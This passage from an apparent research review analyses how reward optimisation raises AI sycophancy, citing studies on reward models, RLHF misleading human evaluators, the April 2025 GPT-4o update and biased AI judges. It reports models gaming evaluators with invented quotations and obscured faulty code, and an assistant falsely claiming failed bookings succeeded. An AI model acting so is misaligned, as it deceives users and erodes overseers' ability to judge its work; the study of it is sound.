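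Under light pressure, the weight e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the agreement rate rises by roughly β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward gap), where p is the base policy's agreement rate. At β = 0.1, the rate in the example rises 2.5 points from 50%. The mean reward gap, and the mixed-pair bias statistic behind it, therefore predict the direction of change when pressure is light.

Developers often combine several signals into one reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, on a sycophantic ChatGPT update, describes reinforcement learning with reward signals "from a variety of sources". Under light optimisation pressure, each signal moves the model toward or away from agreement in proportion to the signal's covariance with agreement and its weight in the reward. Adding one signal that favours agreement can therefore make a reward that used to favour correction favour agreement instead.

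### When the base policy rarely agrees

The table shows the trained policy's agreement rate when the reward gap is 1.

| Base policy agrees | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 74% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5% |

A base policy that almost never agrees is partly protected, because the covariance contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an agreement rate of 50% but only 0.001 at 0.1%. Shapira and colleagues link this to knowledge, since a model that is sure of its facts, whatever the user believes, has few agreeing responses for training to amplify. But the protection weakens as pressure grows, because training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor whatever the base rate. At β = 4, a policy that agreed 5% of the time ends up agreeing 74% of the time. Only a policy that never agrees is protected at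 every pressure, because reweighting can't create new responses.

The same factor is small when the base policy nearly always agrees. In Yang and colleagues' study, SmolLM3 sided with users' opinions 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training. The high starting rate can't fully explain the lack of change, because a gap of 1 and a pressure of 2 would still have raised the rate to 99%. The reward probably didn't favour agreement much on those prompts.

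Real training can depart from the formula in either direction. If the base policy gives some response once in a thousand tries, a training run that samples only a few responses per prompt may never produce it, and so never reinforce it. But training a neural network on one prompt also changes its answers to others, so the model could start agreeing on prompts where it rarely did before. Something like this may have happened to OLMo 3, which Yang and colleagues also tested. Its largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers instead of human preferences.

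### The best-of-N version

Best-of-N selection also reweights the base policy, but the weight depends on how a response ranks. Let U be the probability that a fresh response from the base policy scores no higher than the one in question. A response wins if the other N − 1 draws all score no higher, which has probability U^(N−1), and any of the N draws can be the winner. Selection therefore multiplies the response's base probability by N × U^(N−1). Theorem 3 follows in the same way as Theorem 1, provided there are no ties:

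increase in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)).

Best-of-N selection depends only on how responses rank, so a tiny difference in reward can have a large effect. If every agreeing response scores slightly above every correction, best-of-N returns a correction only when all N draws are corrections. With a base policy that agrees 5% of the time, best-of-N agrees 10% of the time at N = 2 and 81% at N = 32, whether the reward gap is 1 or 0.01. With KL-penalised training at β = 2, a gap of 0.01 would raise agreement only from 5% to 5.1%.

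### Rare responses with very high rewards

As optimisation pressure increases, the exponential weight makes the highest rewards count for more, so a few responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction of change. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example in which all agreeing responses have a reward of 1, most corrections have a reward of 0, and a few corrections have a much higher reward. The middle column below gives results when 1% of corrections have a reward of 4. The last column swaps agreement and correction. In both, the base policy agrees half the time.

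| Pressure β | Agreement, with rare high-reward corrections | Agreement, with rare high-reward agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 19% | 81% |
| 3 | 1% | 99% |

The last column is more worrying. A developer who tested this reward at a pressure of 1 would see sycophancy fall and might reasonably decide to optimise harder. At a pressure of 2, the 1% of agreeing responses that have very high rewards, perhaps the most eloquent ones, would dominate the model's output.

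Best-of-N can take much longer to reverse, because it can't select a rare response until it has drawn one. In the example with rare high-reward corrections, agreement is still 85% at N = 32 and drops below 50% only at about N = 140. So a best-of-32 test is an imperfect guide to what heavier training will do.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues added a user's opinion to factual questions. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggests an answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

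The reward models favoured corrections on most prompts, but on roughly 30 to 40% they gave a higher average reward to responses that agreed with the user. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Some of that minority may not reflect a bias towards falsehood. The instructions may have changed the style of the responses as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may simply reward an encouraging tone. They didn't control for length either. Some of the prompts are also odd choices for measuring sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the templates the user suggests the correct answer. On those prompts, a higher reward for agreement would be harmless or even right.

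The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether the average reward favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N to the responses of a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction.

Some such relationship was likely, since the same reward model was used to measure the gap and select the best-of-N responses. But it wasn't guaranteed, because the gap was an average over responses written on instruction, while best-of-N selected the highest-scoring of another model's ordinary responses. Rare high rewards could have reversed the pattern, though overall they didn't. A version of that second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, but this is weaker evidence because it involves a single pair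 of models.

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested different reward models with the same base policy, OpenChat-3.5. They asked it for feedback on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and measured how far the tone of the feedback followed the user's opinion. As N rose to 32, best-of-N selection with UltraRM, a reward model trained on both human and AI preferences, made the feedback more sycophantic. Selection with Starling-RM, trained only on AI preferences, made it less sycophantic. The reward models also differed in size, so the source of the preferences may not explain the result. But the experiment shows that optimisation can make the same base policy more or less sycophantic, depending on the reward.

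### The Claude 2 preference model

The best-known earlier test, by Sharma and colleagues in 2023, used the preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) that Anthropic had trained for Claude 2. They tracked three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy means praising or criticising a text according to whether the user likes it. Answer sycophancy means changing a factual answer to suit the user's stated belief. Mimicry means repeating a user's mistake, such as attributing a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath.

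| Optimisation | Feedback | Answer | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, Claude 2 preference model | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| Reinforcement learning of Claude 2 | Rose | No reported rise | Rose |
| Reinforcement learning with an older preference model | Rose | Rose | No clear trend |

Optimising against human preferences therefore doesn't make every kind of sycophancy worse. The covariance formula allows for this, because agreement can receive a high reward in feedback on poems and a low one in answers to trivia questions. But Sharma and colleagues didn't report those covariances. Without measured rewards, the formula is compatible with either a rise or a fall in sycophancy, so their results can't confirm it.

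Mimicry is the most puzzling case, since it fell under best-of-N and rose during reinforcement learning with the same preference model. The two methods used different base policies, with best-of-N selecting from the responses of an older Claude model. Reinforcement learning also used its own mix of prompts and may have optimised more strongly against the preference model. A difference in base policies can't explain every such case, though. Papadatos and Freedman found that Starling-LM, which its developers had trained from OpenChat-3.5 using Starling-RM, was more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5, even though best-of-N with that reward model reduced sycophancy. The difference between the two models was marginal and came from only 100 poems.

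Sharma and colleagues also tested the Claude 2 preference model on their 266 misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive sycophantic response to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained the error, the model usually preferred the correction, but it still preferred the sycophantic response 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The comparison favoured the sycophantic responses, which were the same highly optimised ones that the human raters saw. Even so, the reward gap depends on how well the base policy explains its corrections.

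In a last experiment, the researchers instructed a model to deceive and used best-of-N to look for truthful responses in its output. With 4,096 responses per misconception, the Claude 2 preference model still picked a sycophantic one for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth picked a sycophantic one for about 25%, presumably because none of the 4,096 responses was truthful. Sycophancy fell as N grew with the Claude 2 preference model, but it fell more when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation that the preference model scored.

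### Learning the wrong score well

The KL penalty keeps a trained policy near its base policy, but many learning algorithms have no such limit. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that, under a wrong consensus, latent regret grows linearly for those with sublinear regret on the observed score. Sublinear regret means that the score an algorithm loses by not always choosing the top-scoring action grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Good bandit algorithms have this property.

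In the earlier blue-vein example, the biased raters gave the agreeing response a mean score of 8 and the correction a mean score of 7, while the true rewards were 4 and 7.

1. After T rounds, a standard algorithm's observed regret is at most C√(T ln T), where C is a constant.
2. Each correction loses 1 point of observed score, so the agent has given at most C√(T ln T) corrections.
3. It has given the agreeing response in all the other rounds, and each of those lost 3 points of true reward.
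4. Its latent regret is therefore at least 3 × (T − C√(T ln T)).

With C = 1, the agent gives at most about 300 corrections in 10,000 rounds and loses at least 29,000 points of true reward. Over a million rounds, it gives the wrong response at least 99.6% of the time. An agent that chose at random would be wrong half the time.

With more than two actions, the smallest observed lead of the top-scoring action replaces the 1 point in step 2. The proof assumes that the evaluators' biases stay fixed, that one action has the highest average score, and that the algorithm learns the observed score well. In their follow-up paper, Ghasemi and Crowley prove a stronger result for any algorithm that relies only on evaluators' feedback.

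### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

How much would a developer have to change the reward to stop training from increasing sycophancy? Shapira and colleagues consider all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the base policy does. Among these, they look for the one closest to the fully trained policy, measured by KL divergence. Theorem 6 proves that there is exactly one, and that ordinary training produces it if the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response:

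λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative.

Here m₁ is the average weight e^(βr) of the agreeing responses and m₀ is the average weight of the corrections. In the worked example, m₁ is e² and m₀ is 1, so λ = (1/2) × 2 = 1. The penalty cancels the reward gap, so agreement stays at 50% or 5%. The penalty lowers the weight of all agreeing responses by the same factor, so training can still favour a clear correction over a muddled one.

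The right penalty depends on the optimisation pressure, β. In the example with rare high-reward agreement, the right penalty is 0 at β = 1, 0.71 at β = 2 and 1.47 at β = 3. A developer who chose the penalty at low pressure and then trained harder would get more sycophancy than the base policy had.

Calculating a penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the penalties may not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement constant across all false-belief prompts. But agreement on individual prompts can still change a lot. Suppose the base policy agrees half the time on two prompts, the reward gap is 2 on one and 0 on the other, and β is 2. A shared penalty of 1 keeps the average at 50%, while agreement rises to 88% on the first prompt and falls to 12% on the second.

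The penalty also leaves the base policy's sycophancy in place. In the models that Yang and colleagues studied, most of the sycophancy predated preference training, so preventing a further increase would have achieved little. A larger penalty would reduce the base policy's sycophancy too, and in the worked example a penalty of 2 lowers agreement from 50% to 12%.

Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar penalty. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, on about 400 examples labelled as sycophantic or not. They then subtracted the probe's score from UltraRM's reward. More best-of-N selection had made feedback on poems more sycophantic with the original reward, but it made the feedback less sycophantic with the penalty. They left the question of whether the penalty made the responses worse for future work. OpenAI has used a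 related method in a product. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the *GPT-5 System Card*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training.

### Detecting agreement and false beliefs

To apply the penalty, a developer needs to detect when a response agrees with the user. But a response can use selective facts to support the user's belief without endorsing it, and a detector may classify that response as neutral. Training then rewards the agreement that the detector misses. Even a perfect detector would not correct the reward model's other biases, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure towards others. For example, long or confident responses could replace agreeing ones.

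The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, because the penalty should apply only to prompts that contain them. Suppose a user is right, the base policy agrees 90% of the time, the reward gap is 1, and β is 2. Ordinary training would raise agreement to 99%. A penalty of 1 would keep it at 90%, a modest loss, but a penalty of 2 would reduce it to 55%, so the model would contradict a correct user almost half the time.

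Papadatos and Freedman faced this problem when training their probe. If they had used only matters of opinion, the probe would have learned to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, using reviews with known answers so that they could label a response as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong.

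Other methods of reducing sycophancy can also make a model too stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a user's answer with how often they adopted one from a source described as reliable. The two rates rose and fell together across models and across methods for reducing sycophancy, so a less sycophantic model also tended to ignore good evidence.

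The trade-off may be partly avoidable. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had first answered incorrectly. Three models trained with its method accepted users' valid corrections between 65% and 80% of the time, and still resisted false suggestions better than models that simply reasoned step by step.

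The agreement penalty still requires someone to identify the false beliefs. Raters can do this for misconceptions that most of them recognise. But if most raters believe that the blood in veins is blue, they won't mark the blue-vein prompt as containing a false belief, and the penalty will never apply to it.

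## How training can make evaluators less accurate

The earlier calculations gave each evaluator a fixed chance of being right. In practice, that chance depends on the outputs they judge, and training changes the outputs. An evaluator who catches most of a model's mistakes while they are obvious may catch far fewer after developers have trained the model to win approval.

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, 40% contain a crude error and 10% contain a subtle one. Evaluators approve 75% of the correct outputs, 20% of the crude errors and 80% of the subtle errors. Developers train the model on the approved outputs, so the new model produces each kind in the same proportion as it appears among them. They then repeat the process with the new model.

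| Rounds of training | Correct outputs | Outputs approved | Errors approved | Mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 54% | 32% | 29% |
| 1 | 70% | 68% | 50% | 32% |
| 2 | 78% | 73% | 68% | 35% |
| 10 | 72% | 76% | 80% | 40% |

The evaluators judge each kind of output the same way throughout, but they make more mistakes because training removes the errors they can spot and keeps the ones they can't. The first two rounds improve the model. By the tenth, it has become less accurate again, while approval has kept rising. Pooling their judgments helps with crude errors but not subtle ones, since a majority of five independent evaluators would approve 6% of outputs with crude errors and 94% of those with subtle errors.

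Training can also change the evaluators. If a chatbot convinces a user of something false, the user will judge its later answers by that belief. There is much less evidence about this than about changes in the outputs.

### An experiment with real evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately people judged a model's outputs on two tasks with known answers, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning.

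The first task came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. They could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right, which was too little time to read it all. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit.

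The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could write and run their own tests.

These evaluators were probably better than typical crowdworkers. The researchers hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. They also paid more for correct verdicts.

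The model trained against one of three rewards:

- For QuALITY, a task-specific reward model imitated people's earlier judgements of answers and arguments.
- Also for QuALITY, a general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
- For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that evaluators wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, and simple ones.

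The evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49). The correlation with the reward was almost as high as the correlation between one evaluator and another (0.63).

Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them.

| | QuALITY, general reward | QuALITY, task-specific reward | APPS |
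|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

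Error rates rose for 76% of evaluators with the general reward, 71% with the task-specific one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people can't explain the result either. People also didn't try less hard. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

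The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which alerted evaluators to the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Its faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the fault easy to find.

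The model had learned to pass two simple tests per problem. This ability carried over to the three to five tests that an evaluator typically wrote, even though the model had no access to them.

### What these error rates mean for pooling

With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. If that rate applied equally to every question and evaluators judged independently, the jury theorem implies that adding evaluators would make the majority less accurate. The majority would be wrong 72% of the time with 11 evaluators and 96% of the time with 101.

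But the error rate surely varied between questions. If it was 45% on seven in ten questions and 90% on the rest, the average would still be 58.5%. The majority of a very large panel would then be right on 70% of questions, compared with 41.5% for the average evaluator. An average error rate above 50% therefore doesn't prove that the majority is wrong on every question, or even on most of them.

It does prove that the majority is wrong on some. Let *w* be the share of questions on which most evaluators would be wrong. The error rate is at most 100% on those and at most 50% on the others, so

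average error ≤ *w* + (1 − *w*)/2, which means *w* ≥ 2 × (average error) − 1.

An average of 58.5% means that *w* is at least 17%. With only 250 questions, chance could have moved the average by 6 points or more, and an average of 52.4% would lower the minimum for *w* to about 5%.

The 48.2% error rate with the general reward also doesn't show that pooling would help, since a majority can be less accurate than its members.

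The approval rates for wrong outputs are more informative. After training with the general reward, evaluators approved 70.2% of them, so by the same reasoning a majority would approve at least 40% of them. Even if the true approval rate were 9 points lower, a plausible error with about 100 questions, the minimum would be 22%. Before training, all three approval rates were below one half, so they don't establish that a majority would have approved any wrong output. Wen and colleagues report individual verdicts, so the actual share of wrong outputs that a majority would approve is unknown.

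### Training with the true reward

To test whether the imperfect reward caused this effect or any reinforcement learning would have, Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true reward, which they gave only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. People judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

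The programming result is more convincing than the reading result, because evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. In the reading task, the model had learned to choose better answers but not to explain them. Evaluators often said they were unsure, which counted as not approving. Some of the improvement may therefore come from poor explanations rather than from evaluators recognizing wrong answers.

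### A dispute about the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task scored answers without access to the passage during training. The language model received only the start of the passage, and GPT-4o classified about 87% of the questions as unanswerable from that excerpt. Since neither model could usually identify the right answer, the best way for the language model to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively.

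The critics first reran the training with roughly the original general reward. The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, and the trained model chose the same letter for nearly every question. They then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and told the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell.

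Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as a realistic feature of human evaluation. That is a fair reason to withhold text from the reward model, which stood in for a rater with no time to check, but a weak reason to hide most of the passage from the model that had to answer the question, since few developers would do that on purpose.

Chandna and colleagues retrained only the version with the general reward and didn't repeat the human study. Their results therefore cast doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce outputs like the trained model's, but not on the finding that people judged those outputs less accurately. The programming result is less affected, since training cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. But the reward for programming came from two simple tests chosen to imitate evaluators, not from people's judgements of programs.

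The original experiment also used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators under heavy time pressure. More capable models might find correct answers more easily and so have less to gain from persuasion, but they might also argue better when they are wrong. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

Together, the two studies suggest that approval-based training reduces evaluators' accuracy most when a model can easily produce answers that look correct but has difficulty producing ones that are. With the full passage, the model was able to earn reward by answering correctly.

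### When users keep rating the new model

Wen and colleagues trained against fixed rewards. A deployed system can go further, because users rate each new model and their ratings train the next one. Williams and colleagues simulated this cycle, starting with a safety-trained model that almost never behaved harmfully in most of their settings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In the booking example described earlier, the assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It also sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York. A user who changes their mind never discovers that the booking failed, and so has no reason to leave a bad rating.

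The researchers tried adding safety examples to the training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, though in some cases the assistant learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

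On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained about its flattery. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the flattery, and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

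According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of any single change. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

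Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the test users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's other behavioural tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.

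Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI says these testers were more worried about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But the newspaper's sources say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

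The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training was meant to improve. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in the test. The few expert testers judged by a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than a simple headcount would give them.

The incident is a weaker example of evaluators becoming less accurate. Users may have liked flattery just as much before the update, and OpenAI didn't publish how strong their preference was. The test users may also have liked real improvements that came with the flattery. The incident does show that a signal from users' ratings can pass through training and testing into a widely used product without anyone stopping it.

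OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality issues as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, it reported in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback, though it did not describe the change, and that it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

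Whether this helps depends on the measure. OpenAI also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and according to the employees, the sycophantic version had done better on daily returns too. Measuring whether advice turned out well would be more useful, but the results may take months to appear. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences of a response so that evaluators can consider them when giving feedback.

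### What other laboratories have disclosed

Meta has published more detail than OpenAI about training on users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They added this prediction to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

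| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users put hearts on about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase means roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. A very small share of messages therefore determined what the new reward encouraged. Users often left a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and the most heavily optimised version learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. In one conversation, it said goodbye turn after turn while the user typed gibberish.

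The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely respond positively to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Han and colleagues found that the reward model's average scores for ten earlier chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts those chatbots received. They recommend using the reward model to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Those other checks are essential because even a model that predicts hearts almost perfectly would not have helped stop the GPT-4o update if users had given its flattery hearts.

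Anthropic's data are relevant to whether conversations change the evaluators. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe risks of distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some conversations, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and some users later acted on conspiracy theories it had endorsed.

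In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the riskier response.

The share of risky conversations in the feedback data seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues don't know why, and a change in who chose to leave feedback could explain it. The ratings also don't show whether the assistant made users less accurate evaluators by giving them a false belief or only confirmed one they already held. Finding out would require testing what users believed before and after the conversation.

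## AI judges and votes among a model's own answers

Language models cost less than human raters and work faster, so developers often have them judge other models' outputs, sometimes in panels. A panel of AI judges improves on its members only if they make different mistakes. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that judges often get the same things wrong, even when they come from competing companies.

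### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance.

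Random choice is a weak baseline because two people who both miss a question will probably choose the same wrong answer if only one wrong option is plausible. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate of agreement. On its legal questions, the models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, which the paper attributes partly to such options. The cause makes little difference to a panel's vote, since a tempting wrong answer attracts votes whether the question or the training data makes it tempting.

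Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the measure subtracts that expected agreement:

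similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The most capable models, which developers would most like to use as judges, may therefore have the most errors in common.

Newer models also agree with each other more than with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 items of maths tutoring dialogue. Pairs of models scored between 0.76 and 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but the models scored only 0.52 to 0.60 against the diagnosis that human annotators had settled on. A majority vote of the three models scored 0.57, slightly below the best single model. The models probably share an error, but this isn't certain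 because the human diagnosis is also a consensus and could be wrong.

### Judges that favour similar models

A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and misses everything the judge misses. If the two give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 20 questions they both miss, as the 60% rate suggests, the judge scores the weaker model at 72 instead of 60. A stronger model gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80. The judge marks the other ten correct answers wrong and six shared errors right, so it scores the stronger model at 86 instead of 90.

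Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. They found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without giving the judges an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges gave models whose mistakes resembled their own higher marks than the models' accuracy alone would predict.

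AI judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs would pass certain tests, then ran the tests to check. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly record a pass if it had written the program as if an unrelated model had. Most of the other judges showed the same bias, though much more weakly. A likely reason is that a model checking its own program overlooks the same faults it overlooked while writing it. On a different benchmark, a vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

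Judges may also prefer text that is familiar to them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open models, with no judge rating its own answers. It compared how often each family's answers won with the judge from that family and with the other three judges, because the rate at which a judge picks its own family's answers mostly reflects how good those answers are. Qwen's answers, for example, won 62% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54% with the others. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge, token by token, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

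In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked eight answers to each medical question. On average, they ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did, although this includes answers the judge wrote itself.

A panel with one judge from each family can partly cancel these preferences, but not a preference that all the judges share. Awuni and colleagues' judges picked the first answer 78% of the time, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55% of comparisons. If every judge sees the answers in the same order, the majority will often choose the first one because of its position. Developers know about this bias and can remove much of it by showing each pair in both orders, but they have no equally simple way to remove a factual error that the judges share.

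### What a larger panel adds

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families but were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The table compares their majority vote with the best single judge. The first three tasks involve relations between short pieces of text, and RewardBench involves choosing the better of two responses. The last row shows the vote of 15 models on the Colombian law questions.

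| Task | Models voting | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the panels, since a developer without an answer key doesn't know which judge is best. The average judge was right on about 67.5% of the MNLI items, so the panel's 72.0% improves on a judge picked at random. But independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, or estimating their reliability from patterns of agreement, closed at most 11% of the shortfall on any of the four tasks.

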